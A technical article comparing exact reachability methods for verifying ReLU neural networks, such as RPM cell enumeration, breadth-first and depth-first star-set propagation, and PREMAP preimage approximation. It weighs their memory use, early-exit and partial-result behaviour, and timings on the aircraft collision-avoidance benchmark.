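Crossing a facet takes one check per neuron and no LPs. Vincent and Schwager describe it as very fast even for networks with tens of thousands of neurons, so nearly all of RPM's computation goes into finding the facets.

### Why the search finds every cell

RPM doesn't check its list of cells against a known total, so it relies on every cell being reachable from the starting cell by crossing facets. A straight line can be drawn from a point inside the starting cell to a point inside any other cell. If the line passes through a corner or another place where several facets meet, shifting one endpoint slightly avoids it. The line then leaves each cell through the interior of a facet and enters the neighbour on the other side. RPM crosses every facet of every cell it processes, so it finds each cell along the line in turn,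 including the last. The argument also works inside a convex input set, because a straight line between two points in the set stays inside it.

The search must end, because a network has finitely many patterns and RPM processes each one only once. RPM can reach a cell from each of its neighbours, so it generates most patterns several times, but the visited set keeps it from processing them again.

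Moving from one cell to any other usually takes few boundary crossings. Gaines and Bi proved that it takes at most (m + 1)^ℓ, where m is the width of the widest layer and ℓ is the number of hidden layers, regardless of the number of inputs. For four layers of 16 neurons this limit is 83,521, but the distances they measured were far shorter. With four inputs, such networks had about 624,000 cells on average, and the two furthest apart were separated by about 76 crossings. With five inputs, the average rose to about 5 million cells, while the longest distance was about 71 crossings.

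### The running example, cell by cell

All three neurons are off at the input (−0.5, −0.5), so RPM starts with pattern 000. The table shows the search when RPM takes patterns from the waiting list in the order it added them.

| Pattern | Facets inside the square | Patterns across them | New patterns | Waiting list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | x1 = 0; x2 = 0 | 100; 010 | 100, 010 | 100, 010 |
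| 100 | x1 = 0; x2 = 0 | 000; 110 | 110 | 010, 110 |
| 010 | x1 = 0; x2 = 0 | 110; 000 | none | 110 |
| 110 | x1 = 0; x2 = 0; x1 + x2 = 1.5 | 010; 100; 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 111 | x1 + x2 = 1.5 | 110 | none | empty |

In the first cell, the third neuron's half-space condition is 0 ≤ 1.5, which is always true but is not the degenerate condition 0 ≤ 0. The neuron's z is −1.5 throughout the cell, including on its facets, so by the first part of the theorem the neuron stays off when RPM crosses into cell 100 or 010.

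In the last cell, the half-spaces for the first two neurons are redundant, so the only facet left leads back to 110.

RPM makes ten facet crossings, because the five cells share five facets and it crosses each one from both sides. It never produces the three patterns that have no cell in the square.

The last cell in this order is 111, the only one with unsafe inputs. If RPM took the newest pattern first, it would process 000, 010, 110, 111 and then 100, reaching the unsafe cell one step earlier. If it started from (0.9, 0.9), it would process the unsafe cell first. The published algorithm does not specify the processing order or the starting point.

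### Computing reachable sets from the cells

On each cell the network is a single affine map, so RPM can compute reachable sets as it goes. For a forward reachable set, it takes each cell, Ax ≤ b, and finds its image under y = Cx + d. If C has an inverse, we can substitute x = C⁻¹(y − d) into the inequalities:

AC⁻¹y ≤ b + AC⁻¹d.

If C has no inverse, as when a network has more inputs than outputs, the program has to project a polyhedron onto fewer dimensions. Vincent and Schwager do this with block elimination. The forward reachable set is the union of the images. On cell 111 of the running example, C is (1, 1) and d is −1.5, so the image is the interval from 0 to 0.5. The other four cells all map to 0.

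Backward reachable sets are easier, because they never require an inverse or a projection. If the output set is Hy ≤ h, substituting y = Cx + d gives

HCx ≤ h − Hd.

RPM adds these inequalities to those of the cell, and the points that satisfy both sets of inequalities form the part of the backward reachable set that lies in the cell. In the running example, the unsafe set y ≥ 0.25 is written as −y ≤ −0.25. On cell 111, this becomes x1 + x2 ≥ 1.75, which holds in the small triangle at the corner (1, 1). On the other cells, C and d are zero, so the condition becomes 0 ≤ −0.25, which no input satisfies.

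One search can handle several output sets, and each additional set adds one substitution and one intersection per cell. The method also applies to a network that runs repeatedly in a feedback loop, because several copies joined end to end form a single larger ReLU network.

### Related enumerators

The half-space formulas are older than RPM. Vincent and Schwager note that Analytic Marching, a computer-graphics method that Lei and Jia published in 2020, uses similar formulas to find the surface of an object represented by a network. Xu and colleagues' 2021 work on traversing the local polytopes of ReLU networks is closer to RPM. Vincent and Schwager list it among the layer-by-layer methods, but Gaines and Bi describe it as a breadth-first search over cells, similar to their own.

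Gaines and Bi's program, Relucent, is available through PyPI. Like RPM, it starts from the pattern of one input and tests which half-spaces form facets. It processes patterns breadth-first and records every pair of neighbours, producing a graph of which cells are adjacent. Gaines and Bi assume that the weights are in general position, so Relucent obtains each neighbour by flipping a single neuron.

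Relucent's LP test also differs slightly from RPM's. RPM removes the half-space it is testing, whereas Relucent keeps it but moves its boundary outwards by 1. If the maximum of a·x then exceeds the original limit b, the half-space forms a facet. Gaines and Bi loosen the constraint to reduce numerical errors. This also prevents a·x from growing without limit, which can happen in an unbounded cell if the constraint is removed.

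According to its PyPI page, *Relucent* avoids computing vertices, which makes local searches faster when there are many inputs. Full enumeration is still not feasible for every network. Gaines and Bi stopped the search after 8 million cells on a housing-price network with eight inputs and 128 hidden neurons.

*Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) describes a method that cuts the edges of existing cells wherever a neuron's boundary crosses them, instead of walking between cells. The method can run entirely on a graphics processor. It outputs a set of vertices, so a program that needs each cell as a list of half-spaces has to convert them.

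### Networks where many hyperplanes meet at one point

In November 2026, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues reported in *Hyperlyve* that RPM gave incorrect results on two of the eight networks they ran it on. Both are small. One has three inputs, 48 hidden neurons and 8,222 cells, and the other has six inputs, 24 hidden neurons and 284 cells. Both serve as Lyapunov functions, which are zero at an equilibrium, positive everywhere else and decreasing as the system moves, and so prove that the system settles at that equilibrium. To build such networks, Yarbrough and colleagues fix the first layer's biases at zero, so every first-layer hyperplane passes through the origin. In the three-input network, 24 planes meet there, while no more than three would if they were in general position.

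Yarbrough and colleagues attribute the errors to this crowding at the origin but do not identify the step that fails. The neighbour theorem is an unlikely cause, since its proof does not limit how many hyperplanes may meet at a point. The redundancy test is a more likely cause, because it has to compare two numbers that are exactly equal.

The lines x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x1 = x2 all pass through the origin, and one of the cells they form is 0 ≤ x2 ≤ x1. The constraint x1 ≥ 0 is redundant for this cell, but its boundary touches the cell at the origin. RPM writes the constraint as −x1 ≤ 0 and tests it with an LP that maximises −x1 subject to the other two constraints. The maximum is exactly 0, and RPM checks whether it is greater than 0, so a rounding error in the twelfth decimal place can reverse the result.

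RPM would then try to cross a facet that does not exist. Flipping the first neuron gives the conditions x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ x1, which only the origin satisfies. The theorem does not cover this pattern, because it assumes a real neighbour on the other side. RPM would still add the false pattern to the waiting list and continue the search from it. A program that allows a wider margin for rounding could instead discard a real but very narrow facet and miss any cells that the search can reach only through it.

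Such ties do not occur in general position, where every hyperplane that touches a cell forms one of its facets. This may be why RPM can work on many ordinary networks but fail on these two.

The failure does not seem inherent in cell enumeration. Relucent completed both networks without a reported error, although its theory assumes general position. Hyperlyve, Yarbrough and colleagues' own program, also crosses facets, but it flips coincident hyperplanes together and accepts the set on the other side as a cell only after an LP confirms that the set has an interior.

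## What must each strategy keep in memory?

Vincent and Schwager argue in their 2021 conference paper that RPM needs less memory than layer-by-layer propagation. They write that a layer-by-layer program must keep all its intermediate polyhedra and affine maps until it finishes, because later neurons may still split them. RPM completes one cell at a time, so it can write the cell and its affine map to disk and keep only the activation pattern in memory. They repeat the argument in the journal version. Neither paper measures memory use, but we can check the argument by counting bytes.

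### The size of a pattern and of a star set

For an aircraft network with 300 hidden neurons, a pattern stored as one on/off bit per neuron takes 38 bytes, so a million patterns take about 38 MB. A program that uses a whole byte for each on/off value needs 300 MB, and the lookup table for the patterns adds some more.

RPM keeps each pattern it has found either on the waiting list or in the visited set, so its memory use grows with the number of cells found. It needs the half-spaces of only one cell at a time. Each half-space consists of five coefficients and a limit, so 300 half-spaces take about 14 kB at 8 bytes per number. These figures apply only if the program writes finished cells to disk. The published pseudocode instead adds them to a list in memory and returns the list at the end.

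A star set is much larger than a pattern. In a hidden layer of an aircraft network it has these parts:

| Part | Numbers stored | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Centre c | 50 | 400 |
| Matrix G | 50 × 5 = 250 | 2,000 |
| Polytope P, at most 310 inequalities | 310 × 6 = 1,860 | 14,880 |
| Total | 2,160 | 17,280 |

P starts with 10 inequalities for the input box and gains one at each split, so it has 310 only if the set has split at every neuron. Most sets split far less often, so they are smaller. The 17 kB total is therefore an upper limit, and it is about 450 times the size of a pattern.

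### Breadth-first propagation

Bak and colleagues counted 484,555 paths for property 2 on network N₄,₂. The property holds there, so an exact program has to follow them all. A breadth-first search holds nearly half a million sets in memory at once by the end of the last hidden layer. They take about 8.4 GB at 17 kB each.

We can also calculate a lower limit on the memory that breadth-first propagation needs. A tree of two-way splits with 484,555 leaves has an average of at least about 19 splits per path, because 2^19 is about 524,000. The average star set then has at least 29 inequalities and takes about 3.8 kB, so all the sets together take about 1.8 GB. RPM would need about 18 MB to store the patterns of the same cells, which is about a hundredth as much, or less.

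A layer-by-layer program does not have to keep every intermediate polyhedron. When a set splits, its two halves replace it, so the program does not keep the sets from earlier layers. It could also move part of its waiting list to disk, since the sets do not interact. RPM's visited set is harder to move to disk because RPM has to search that set each time it crosses a facet.

The argument fits the three exact methods that Vincent and Schwager cite, those of Xiang, Tran, Yang and their colleagues, all of which can run breadth-first. But Bak and colleagues had already published a depth-first version in 2020.

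### Depth-first propagation

A set can no longer split once it has passed the last hidden neuron, so the program can check it against the unsafe set and then discard it or write it to disk, as RPM does with a finished cell. In depth-first order, sets finish throughout the run, so they do not accumulate in memory.

The number of unfinished sets also has a fixed limit, because the waiting list never holds more than one set per neuron. At each split, the program puts one half on the list and continues with the other. A path passes each neuron once, so it adds at most one set per neuron. When the path reaches the output, the program takes up the waiting set that has advanced furthest. Any sets it then adds come from later neurons, which have no sets still waiting.

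For an aircraft network, the limit is 300 sets, which take up about 5 MB at 17 kB each. A more careful count gives about 3 MB, because the sets that split off early have few inequalities. Neither figure depends on the number of cells.

In the running example, the path to cell 111 splits at all three neurons. When the program reaches the output on this path, it still has three sets in memory to process: the half of the square where x1 ≤ 0, the quarter where x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ 0, and cell 110. It finishes cell 110 first and then the quarter, which is cell 100. Then it returns to the half where x1 ≤ 0 and splits it at the second neuron.

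Depth-first propagation needs no visited set, because each cell lies at the end of exactly one path. RPM needs one because it can reach the same cell from each of that cell's neighbours. Changing RPM's search order does not reduce the total number of patterns stored, only how they are split between the waiting list and the visited set.

The table compares the two strategies on N₄,₂ and on a problem with 100 million cells.

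| Method | Kept in memory | 484,555 cells | 100 million cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first propagation | All sets at the current neuron | 1.8–8.4 GB | 0.4–1.7 TB |
| RPM | The pattern of every cell found | 18 MB | 3.8 GB |
| Depth-first propagation | The waiting sets of one path | up to 5 MB | up to 5 MB |

RPM uses less memory than the depth-first limit with fewer than about 140,000 cells, but at that size both need only a few megabytes. In the largest example in the journal paper, time was a greater constraint than memory. Vincent and Schwager needed 44 hours to find 93,298 cells on a desktop computer with 64 GB of memory. Even if that network had 10,000 neurons, its patterns would take only about 117 MB.

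On property 7 of the aircraft benchmark, Bak and colleagues followed hundreds of millions of paths on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. A breadth-first program would have needed hundreds of gigabytes. They used 12 threads, each with its own waiting list, which raises the limit on the lists' combined size to roughly 60 MB. Their program also stores extra data with each set, such as bounds on the neurons' values, but this does not change the order of magnitude. They chose depth-first order mainly because it finds unsafe inputs sooner, and mention the much smaller waiting list as a further advantage.

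So the memory claim holds for breadth-first propagation and fails for depth-first propagation.

### Splitting without computing reachable sets

*Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) uses the same splitting scheme to find only the cells, applying it recursively, one neuron at a time. One of its test networks, with 8 inputs and a single layer of 128 neurons, formed 386,566 cells. On such a network, the recursion never has more than 128 unfinished pieces waiting, although the list of finished cells still grows.

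*Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) divides the same kind of work among 99 processes. Each process takes one first-layer pattern, finds all the cells that share it, writes them to a file and takes another. The largest networks had two hidden layers of 15 neurons and more than 100 million cells. At most 2^15 = 32,768 of these cells can share a first-layer pattern, so the 99 processes together never hold more than about 3.2 million cells at once. Yarbrough and colleagues also divide the cells into independent groups, so Hyperlyve needs no shared queue.

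### Cell enumeration with a smaller record

A program that crosses facets also doesn't need to store every cell if it works strictly breadth-first, processing all the cells one crossing from the start, then all those two crossings away, and so on. The distances of two neighbouring cells from the start differ by at most one, so when the program processes the cells at distance 10, it can reach only cells at distances 9, 10 and 11. It can delete the patterns of all cells nearer than 9. In the running example, it can delete 000 by the time it processes 110.

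The saving depends on how many cells lie at each distance. In Gaines and Bi's five-input networks, about 5 million cells lay within about 71 crossings of each other. That averages at least 70,000 cells per distance, or 210,000 for three distances. The most crowded distances will have more, but probably far fewer than 5 million. The RPM pseudocode does not use this shortcut and keeps every visited pattern.

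Reverse search, which Avis and Fukuda published in 1996, needs no visited set. As Drammis and colleagues describe it, the search gives every cell except the first exactly one parent among its neighbours. When the program crosses a facet, it works out the parent of the cell on the other side. If that parent is the cell it has just left, it enters the new cell. Otherwise it turns back, because it enters that cell from its parent at another point in the search.

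In a network with one hidden layer, we can choose each cell's parent by numbering the neurons. We consider only the facets whose neurons are in a different state in the starting cell. The parent is the cell across the facet whose neuron has the lowest number. Each step to a parent leaves one fewer neuron in a different state from the starting cell, so these steps always lead back to the start.

The first layer of the running example divides the square into four quarters. If the search starts where both neurons are off, the parent of the quarter where both are on is the quarter across x1 = 0, where only the second neuron is on. The program also reaches the both-on quarter from the quarter where only the first neuron is on. Because that quarter is not the parent, the program turns back, and it processes the both-on quarter only once.

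The program needs to store only the patterns on the path from the starting cell to the current one, which take about 11 kB for a single layer of 300 neurons. It could also recompute them from the parent rule instead of storing them.

This rule can fail in a deeper network, because a neuron may switch off and on again between the starting cell and another cell. Take a network with one input x, whose first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and whose second layer has one neuron with z = |x| − 1. That neuron is on when x is below −1 or above 1. If the search starts below −1, the cell above 1 has no parent, so the search would miss it. The cell's only facet is at x = 1, where the second-layer neuron switches, but that neuron is on in both this cell and the starting cell.

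Drammis and colleagues avoid this by treating the layers separately. Inside a cell formed by the earlier layers, the next layer's boundaries are flat, so a search designed for ordinary hyperplanes works there. They only sketch a version that uses reverse search for the first layer, and their program splits the deeper layers neuron by neuron. They report that splitting is significantly faster than reverse search in most tests, although the two have the same best known worst-case bound. Reverse search must compute a cell's parent every time it reaches the cell from a neighbour, whereas RPM only looks up a pattern.

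An even simpler method tries all 2^N patterns one after another and uses an LP to check whether each has a cell. It stores only the current pattern, but an aircraft network has about 2 × 10^90 patterns to try. Stargalla and colleagues use an algorithm of this kind in their work on the complexity of counting.

### Storing the whole reachable set

A program that only needs to determine whether the network is safe can discard each cell after checking it. If the user wants the whole reachable set, a program has to store every piece, whichever strategy it uses. Drammis and colleagues' program, for instance, combines all the files into one set of patterns at the end.

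The size of this result depends on the format. An aircraft network's affine map from five inputs to five outputs takes 30 numbers, and a cell with ten sides takes another 60. That makes 720 bytes per cell, or about 350 MB for the 484,555 cells of N₄,₂. Finished star sets would take at least 800 MB, because they keep inequalities that later splits have made redundant. A program can remove these, but it has to solve more LPs to find them.

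Both strategies can also store just the patterns, which take 18 MB. A program can rebuild each cell and its affine map from the pattern and the network's weights, but it must solve LPs to find the facets again.

### Networks that process images

The depth-first limit of 5 MB depends on the aircraft networks being small. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) applied star sets to VGG16 and VGG19, two large image classifiers. An ImageStar's centre and directions are images with one or more channels. The first hidden layer of VGG19 outputs 224 × 224 × 64 values, about 3.2 million, so one image at that layer takes about 26 MB. A set with 100 directions takes about 2.4 GB.

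That last figure comes from an over-approximation, which adds a direction to the set wherever the exact method would split it. Splitting produces more sets but adds no directions. If the input set varies along a single direction, as in the VGG experiments, each exact set takes about 51 MB after the first layer. A depth-first program that has split 100 times in that layer would therefore hold about 5 GB of waiting sets. It could save most of this memory by storing only the on/off choices that led to each waiting set and recomputing the set later. StarV's sparse format also reduces the size of each set.

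RPM's patterns grow as well. The first hidden layer of VGG19 alone needs 3.2 million bits, or 0.4 MB per cell.

Published memory failures give little information about the exact strategies. Tran and colleagues report that an over-approximating method ran out of memory in four of nine tests on a network for handwritten digits. Their exact method completed all 24 VGG tests on a computer with 63 GB of memory, but they do not give its peak memory use. Bak and colleagues note that every tool in an earlier evaluation either timed out or ran out of memory for property 2 on N₄,₂, but they do not distinguish the two outcomes.

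### Compact descriptions of the exact set

The input set and the network's weights completely define the reachable set, so the size of an exact description does not have to depend on the number of cells. An aircraft network has only about 13,000 weights. Several verification methods turn this information into a mixed-integer linear program, an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has one yes/no variable for each neuron, as Bak and colleagues explain.

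Suppose that a neuron's z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. We can then describe y = max(0, z) with a variable t that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ut, y ≤ z − l(1 − t).

If t is 1, the second and fourth conditions make y equal to z. If t is 0, the first and third make y equal to 0. For the third neuron of the running example, l is −1.5 and u is 0.5, so the last two conditions are y ≤ 0.5t and y ≤ z + 1.5(1 − t).

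An aircraft network needs at most 300 such variables and 1,200 inequalities. Together with the weights, they take up roughly 130 kB of memory, however many cells the network has.

Hybrid zonotopes store similar information in a form closer to a star set:

x = c + Gα + Hβ.

Each entry of α lies between −1 and 1, each entry of β is either −1 or 1, and linear equations link α and β. Every allowed choice of β gives one convex piece of the set, so a few hundred entries can describe very many pieces.

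In either format, writing down the exact set takes little computation, but answering questions about it takes a lot. To find out whether the set contains an unsafe output, a solver has to search through the on/off choices. If it branches on these choices, it has to keep its own list of unfinished cases, whose length again depends on the search order.

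## What does each strategy have to show if it is stopped early?

An anytime algorithm has a usable result even if we stop it before it finishes. Vincent and Schwager claim that RPM is anytime and layer-by-layer propagation is not, but they use the word in two senses. In their conference paper, it means that RPM can end the search as soon as it finds one counterexample, which is enough to show that the network is unsafe. In the journal version, it also means that if the computer fails or runs out of memory, the cells found so far are still correct and may be useful.

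Early exit helps only when the network is unsafe. A safe network has no counterexample, so the search has to run to the end, and if time runs out first, we have only the partial result.

### Early exit

Vincent and Schwager write that all earlier exact methods go layer by layer and must solve the whole problem before they can give any verdict, safe or unsafe. This is true of breadth-first propagation. No set reaches the output until every set has passed the last hidden neuron, so the program does nearly all its work before it checks the first output set. In the running example, it performs all seven sign tests before that check.

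Depth-first propagation does not have this limitation. The loop that Bak and colleagues use ends as soon as a set reaches the output and intersects the unsafe set. In depth-first order, the first set reaches the output after at most one sign test per neuron, or at most three tests in the running example and 300 in an aircraft network. Their paper came out months before the first version of the RPM paper, but neither the conference nor the journal version of the RPM paper cites it.

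Even the face-lattice method of Yang and colleagues, which Vincent and Schwager do cite, allows early exit. After the first few layers, its mixed order takes each set to the output separately, so the program could test each one as it arrives.

### Breadth-first against depth-first on 180 problems

Bak and colleagues measured how much the order matters. They ran both versions of their program on properties 1 to 4 of the aircraft benchmark for all 45 networks, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. They report that the breadth-first version solved around 90 of the 180 problems and the depth-first version around 120. Counting the entries in their full results gives 90 and 124:

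| Correct answer | Problems | Solved breadth-first | Solved depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 135 | 84 | 84 |
| Unsafe | 45 | 6 | 40 |
| Total | 180 | 90 | 124 |

All 34 extra solutions are for unsafe networks. They are counterexamples to property 2, on which the breadth-first version did not finish any network. The two versions certified the same 84 safe problems in similar times, as expected, because both have to process the same sets.

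Depth-first order does not guarantee an early counterexample. It failed to find five of the 39 violations of property 2 within the time limit, and the very long search on property 7 was also depth-first.

### How soon the unsafe cell turns up

In the running example, either strategy can reach the unsafe cell, 111, first or last. RPM's order depends on where it starts, and the order of depth-first propagation depends on which half the program follows first after a split.

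| Method | Choice | Order of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first propagation | "On" half first | 111, 110, 100, 010, 000 |
| Depth-first propagation | "Off" half first | 000, 010, 100, 110, 111 |
| RPM | Start at (0.9, 0.9), oldest pattern first | 111, 110, then the rest |
| RPM | Start at (−0.5, −0.5), oldest pattern first | 000, 100, 010, 110, 111 |

The pseudocode by Bak and colleagues adds the "off" half to the waiting list before the "on" half. A program that breaks ties by taking the newest set would therefore follow the "on" half first and, by luck, find the counterexample on its first path. If the unsafe inputs were in cell 000 instead, the same program would reach them last, while RPM starting from (−0.5, −0.5) would find them at once. Vincent and Schwager describe RPM as starting from a random cell, so how soon it finds unsafe inputs also depends partly on chance.

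If the unsafe cell is d crossings from the start, RPM has to process at least d other cells first. Starting from 000, for example, it cannot reach 111 before the fourth cell. Depth-first propagation doesn't have this constraint, because it can reach any cell on its first path if it makes the right choice at each split.

Cell enumeration can also mix the two orders. In Hyperlyve, by Yarbrough and colleagues, a worker searches the cells that one layer creates inside a cell of the previous layer, crossing facets breadth-first. It passes on each new cell immediately, so other workers can start on the next layer before the first search finishes. Complete cells therefore appear early, and Hyperlyve tests each one as soon as it has been through the last hidden layer.

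Hyperlyve makes early exit optional because users may want more than one counterexample to feed back into training. In one example with two inputs and 16 cells, ten cells violated the conditions. Stopping at the first violation would have produced one counterexample instead of ten.

### What a partial result proves

If time runs out before the program finds a counterexample, every cell it has tested is safe, but we have learned nothing about the others. In the last row of the table above, RPM has certified 31/32 of the input square after four cells, and all the unsafe inputs are in the remaining 1/32.

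A partial forward reachable set is therefore a poor basis for a safety claim. It contains only outputs that the network can produce, but it may omit some of them, and a safety proof must cover them all. After those four cells, the partial set contains only the output 0, while the full set is the interval from 0 to 0.5.

A partial backward reachable set is more useful because every input in it leads to the chosen outputs, even if other inputs do too. If we want those outputs, we can rely on the network for the inputs found so far and use another controller elsewhere. Vincent and Schwager use this when they grow regions of attraction (sets of states from which a system settles at an equilibrium), since each intermediate region is already valid.

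A breadth-first run that stops in the middle layers has no output sets. Its unfinished sets cover the entire input set, but the program has not tested any of them, so they do not certify any part of the input set by themselves. We can save them and resume later, or pass them to another method.

When a depth-first run is stopped early, the few polytopes on its waiting list contain exactly the inputs still to check, because the finished and waiting sets together make up the whole input set. Each completed branch also settles a whole convex polytope, such as the half where x1 ≥ 0.

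RPM's waiting list is less informative, because it contains only neighbours of cells it has already processed. If RPM starts at (0.9, 0.9) and stops after one cell, the list contains 110 but not the other three cells. We can still describe the remaining inputs as everything outside the finished cells, but that set is usually not convex. The advantage is that RPM's finished cells form a connected patch around the starting point. If RPM works breadth-first, it finishes all the cells within a given number of crossings before going further, which is useful to someone who mainly cares about inputs near that point.

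Neither of these advantages requires the program to finish. So the journal paper's statement that a layer-by-layer computation leaves "no usable result" when it ends early is true for breadth-first order but not for depth-first order. The same applies to the claim about early exit.

### Measuring how much a partial run has covered

A user who gets a partial result needs to know how much of the input set it covers. The number of cells found so far doesn't show this, because the program does not know the total in advance and cells differ greatly in size. In the running example, which has five cells, cell 000 fills a quarter of the square and cell 111 only 1/32. In an aircraft-taxiing example, Vincent and Schwager plotted some polyhedra as points because the polyhedra were too small to draw as areas.

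A better measure is the share of the input set's volume that the program has finished with. The volume of a polytope is hard to compute exactly in higher dimensions, but we can estimate the share by drawing random inputs and counting how many the program has finished with. For RPM, we run the network on each input and look up its activation pattern in the visited set. For depth-first propagation, we check whether the input lies in any waiting polytope. If it doesn't, the program has finished with it. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error is at most half a percentage point.

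Published comparisons could easily include the percentage of the input set certified before a run stopped. Bak and colleagues report only a dash for a run that reaches the time limit, whether the program had certified 1 per cent of the set or 99 per cent.

Volume has weaknesses too. It gives every input the same weight, although some situations occur far more often than others. It can also be misleading for images, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions nearly all the volume lies close to the edge of the allowed set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *PREMAP* that the volume grows by tens of orders of magnitude when the allowed change to each pixel of a small image rises from 0.06 to 0.07. The images within 0.06 are therefore a tiny fraction of the larger set, so a method could leave all of them unchecked and still report almost complete coverage.

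### Anytime preimage approximation

PREMAP itself is a method built around partial results. It computes backward reachable sets, which its literature calls preimages, but it approximates them instead of finding every cell. It can produce an over-approximation, or an under-approximation, which contains only inputs that certainly lead to the chosen outputs. The under-approximation works as follows:

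1. The program computes a linear bound on the network's output over the whole input box. Wherever the bound satisfies the output condition, the network does too, so those inputs form the first polytope.
2. It splits the box in two, either at the midpoint of one input or where one neuron switches, and computes new bounds on each part. The bounds are usually tighter on smaller parts.
3. It then chooses the part where its polytope falls furthest short of the true preimage in estimated volume, splits that part, and repeats.

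Whenever we stop the program, the union of its polytopes is a valid under-approximation.

We can follow these steps on the running example, taking the outputs below 0.25 as the ones we want. A ReLU whose z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, never rises above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). Over the whole square this gives h1 ≤ (x1 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x2 + 1)/2. The third neuron's z lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so y ≤ (h1 + h2)/4. Combining the three bounds gives

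y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/8,

which is below 0.25 when x1 + x2 < 0. One round of bounding has certified half the square, before any splitting. Further splits extend the result:

| Latest split | Inputs certified | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| None | x1 + x2 < 0 | 50% |
| x1 = 0 | The left half, and the right half where 2x1 + x2 < 1 | 75% |
| x2 = 0, in the right half | All but the upper right quarter, and that quarter where x1 + x2 < 1 | 87.5% |
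| x1 + x2 = 1.5, in the upper right quarter | Everything where x1 + x2 < 1.75 or either input is negative | 99.2% |

The last row is the exact answer. The program reaches it with four pieces instead of five cells because it can certify the left half without separating cells 000 and 010.

Zhang and colleagues define coverage as the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage. They tested their method on a parking network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons, aiming for 90 per cent coverage. The under-approximation took 1.1 seconds on average and reached 94.5 per cent with four polytopes. An exact method that Matoba and Fleuret published in 2020 took about 3,175 seconds and produced 13 polytopes. On nine collision-avoidance networks from another aircraft system, the under-approximation took 10.8 seconds on average and covered 91 per cent, while computing the exact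 preimage took 6,363 seconds on average.

These times probably overstate how long an exact answer takes. A network with two inputs and 20 neurons should have only a few hundred cells, and Vincent and Schwager processed 2,781 cells of a larger two-input network in 87 seconds on a 2013 laptop. Much of the gap probably comes from the particular program that Zhang and colleagues used to compute the exact answer.

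PREMAP's main advantage is that it returns a partial result on problems it cannot finish. In one test, on a handwritten-digit classifier with six hidden layers of 100 neurons, the input set allowed any change to an 8 × 7 patch of pixels in a corner. PREMAP reached its iteration limit with polytopes that covered about 21 per cent of the preimage. In another test, the leading verifier α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes that covered the whole input set, up to sampling error.

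Each polytope comes with a proof, but the coverage figure is an estimate. The samples can all miss a small unsafe set, so an estimate of 100 per cent does not certify safety. *PREMAP* also describes an algorithm for checking a weaker claim, that at least a share p of the inputs lead to acceptable outputs. It returns "true" once the polytopes cover that share, "false" if it has split every neuron without reaching the share, and "unknown" if it reaches the iteration limit first. The running example satisfies this property for p = 0.99 even though it is unsafe, because the unsafe triangle fills only 1/128 of the square. This algorithm also estimates volumes by sampling, so its result can be wrong when the true share is very close to p.

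*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) criticises this reliance on sampling. No theoretical bound predicts how much work these methods need to reach a given coverage, so they must keep estimating their coverage as they run, which can become slow on large problems.

The approach goes back to *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), which included the anytime under-approximation but not the over-approximation. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extended PREMAP to convolutional networks, the standard type for images, and to attacks in which a sticker or a patch of light hides part of a picture.

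Partial coverage of the unsafe inputs can also be useful. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) presents a method for training networks that certify which states of a system are safe. The method approximates whole unsafe regions rather than looking for single counterexamples, with up to 95 per cent coverage in one illustration, and uses these regions to correct the network in fewer rounds of training. The remaining 5 per cent could still contain violations, so the trained network goes through a separate formal verification at the end.

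## Which strategy was faster on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks?

Vincent and Schwager timed RPM against a layer-by-layer program on four of the aircraft networks. All four tests used property 3, which forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. The layer-by-layer program was the face-lattice method of Yang and colleagues, which Vincent and Schwager considered the fastest exact reachability method at the time. They also ran Reluplex and its faster successor, Marabou, two solvers that look for a single unsafe input instead of computing reachable sets. Each program had one core of a 2013 laptop. The times are in seconds:

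| Network | Property 3 | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₇ | violated | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| N₁,₈ | violated | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| N₃,₈ | holds | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| N₅,₆ | holds | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

RPM was hundreds of times faster than the face-lattice program on the unsafe networks, but took 2.1 and 1.8 times as long on the safe ones. These four rows are the basis for the paper's summary that RPM finds unsafe actions many times faster than the best existing method and takes about twice as long to certify that there are none. The Vincent and Schwager journal article has the same table.

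RPM was faster than both solvers, Reluplex and Marabou, in every row. It certified the safe networks in less than a tenth of Reluplex's time and a little over half of Marabou's.

### Time per cell

Yang and colleagues counted the cells in each of these input sets: 500 for N₁,₇, 393 for N₁,₈, 654 for N₃,₈ and 1,143 for N₅,₆. Dividing the face-lattice times by these counts gives 13 to 15 milliseconds per cell on all four networks. The program took as long per cell on the unsafe networks as on the safe ones, so it evidently processed every cell. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' description of their experiments, in which the program computes all the output sets before comparing them with the unsafe set.

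Their own runs, with eight processors on a faster desktop computer, took 1.20, 0.99, 1.68 and 3.15 seconds on the four networks. The old laptop took about 5.5 times as long on each.

RPM took 28 to 30 milliseconds per cell on the safe networks. At that rate, 0.01 seconds is too short to process one cell completely, so RPM almost certainly found an unsafe input in the first cell it examined. Processing all 500 cells of N₁,₇ would have taken it about 15 seconds, twice as long as the face-lattice program took, so its large advantage on the unsafe networks comes entirely from stopping early.

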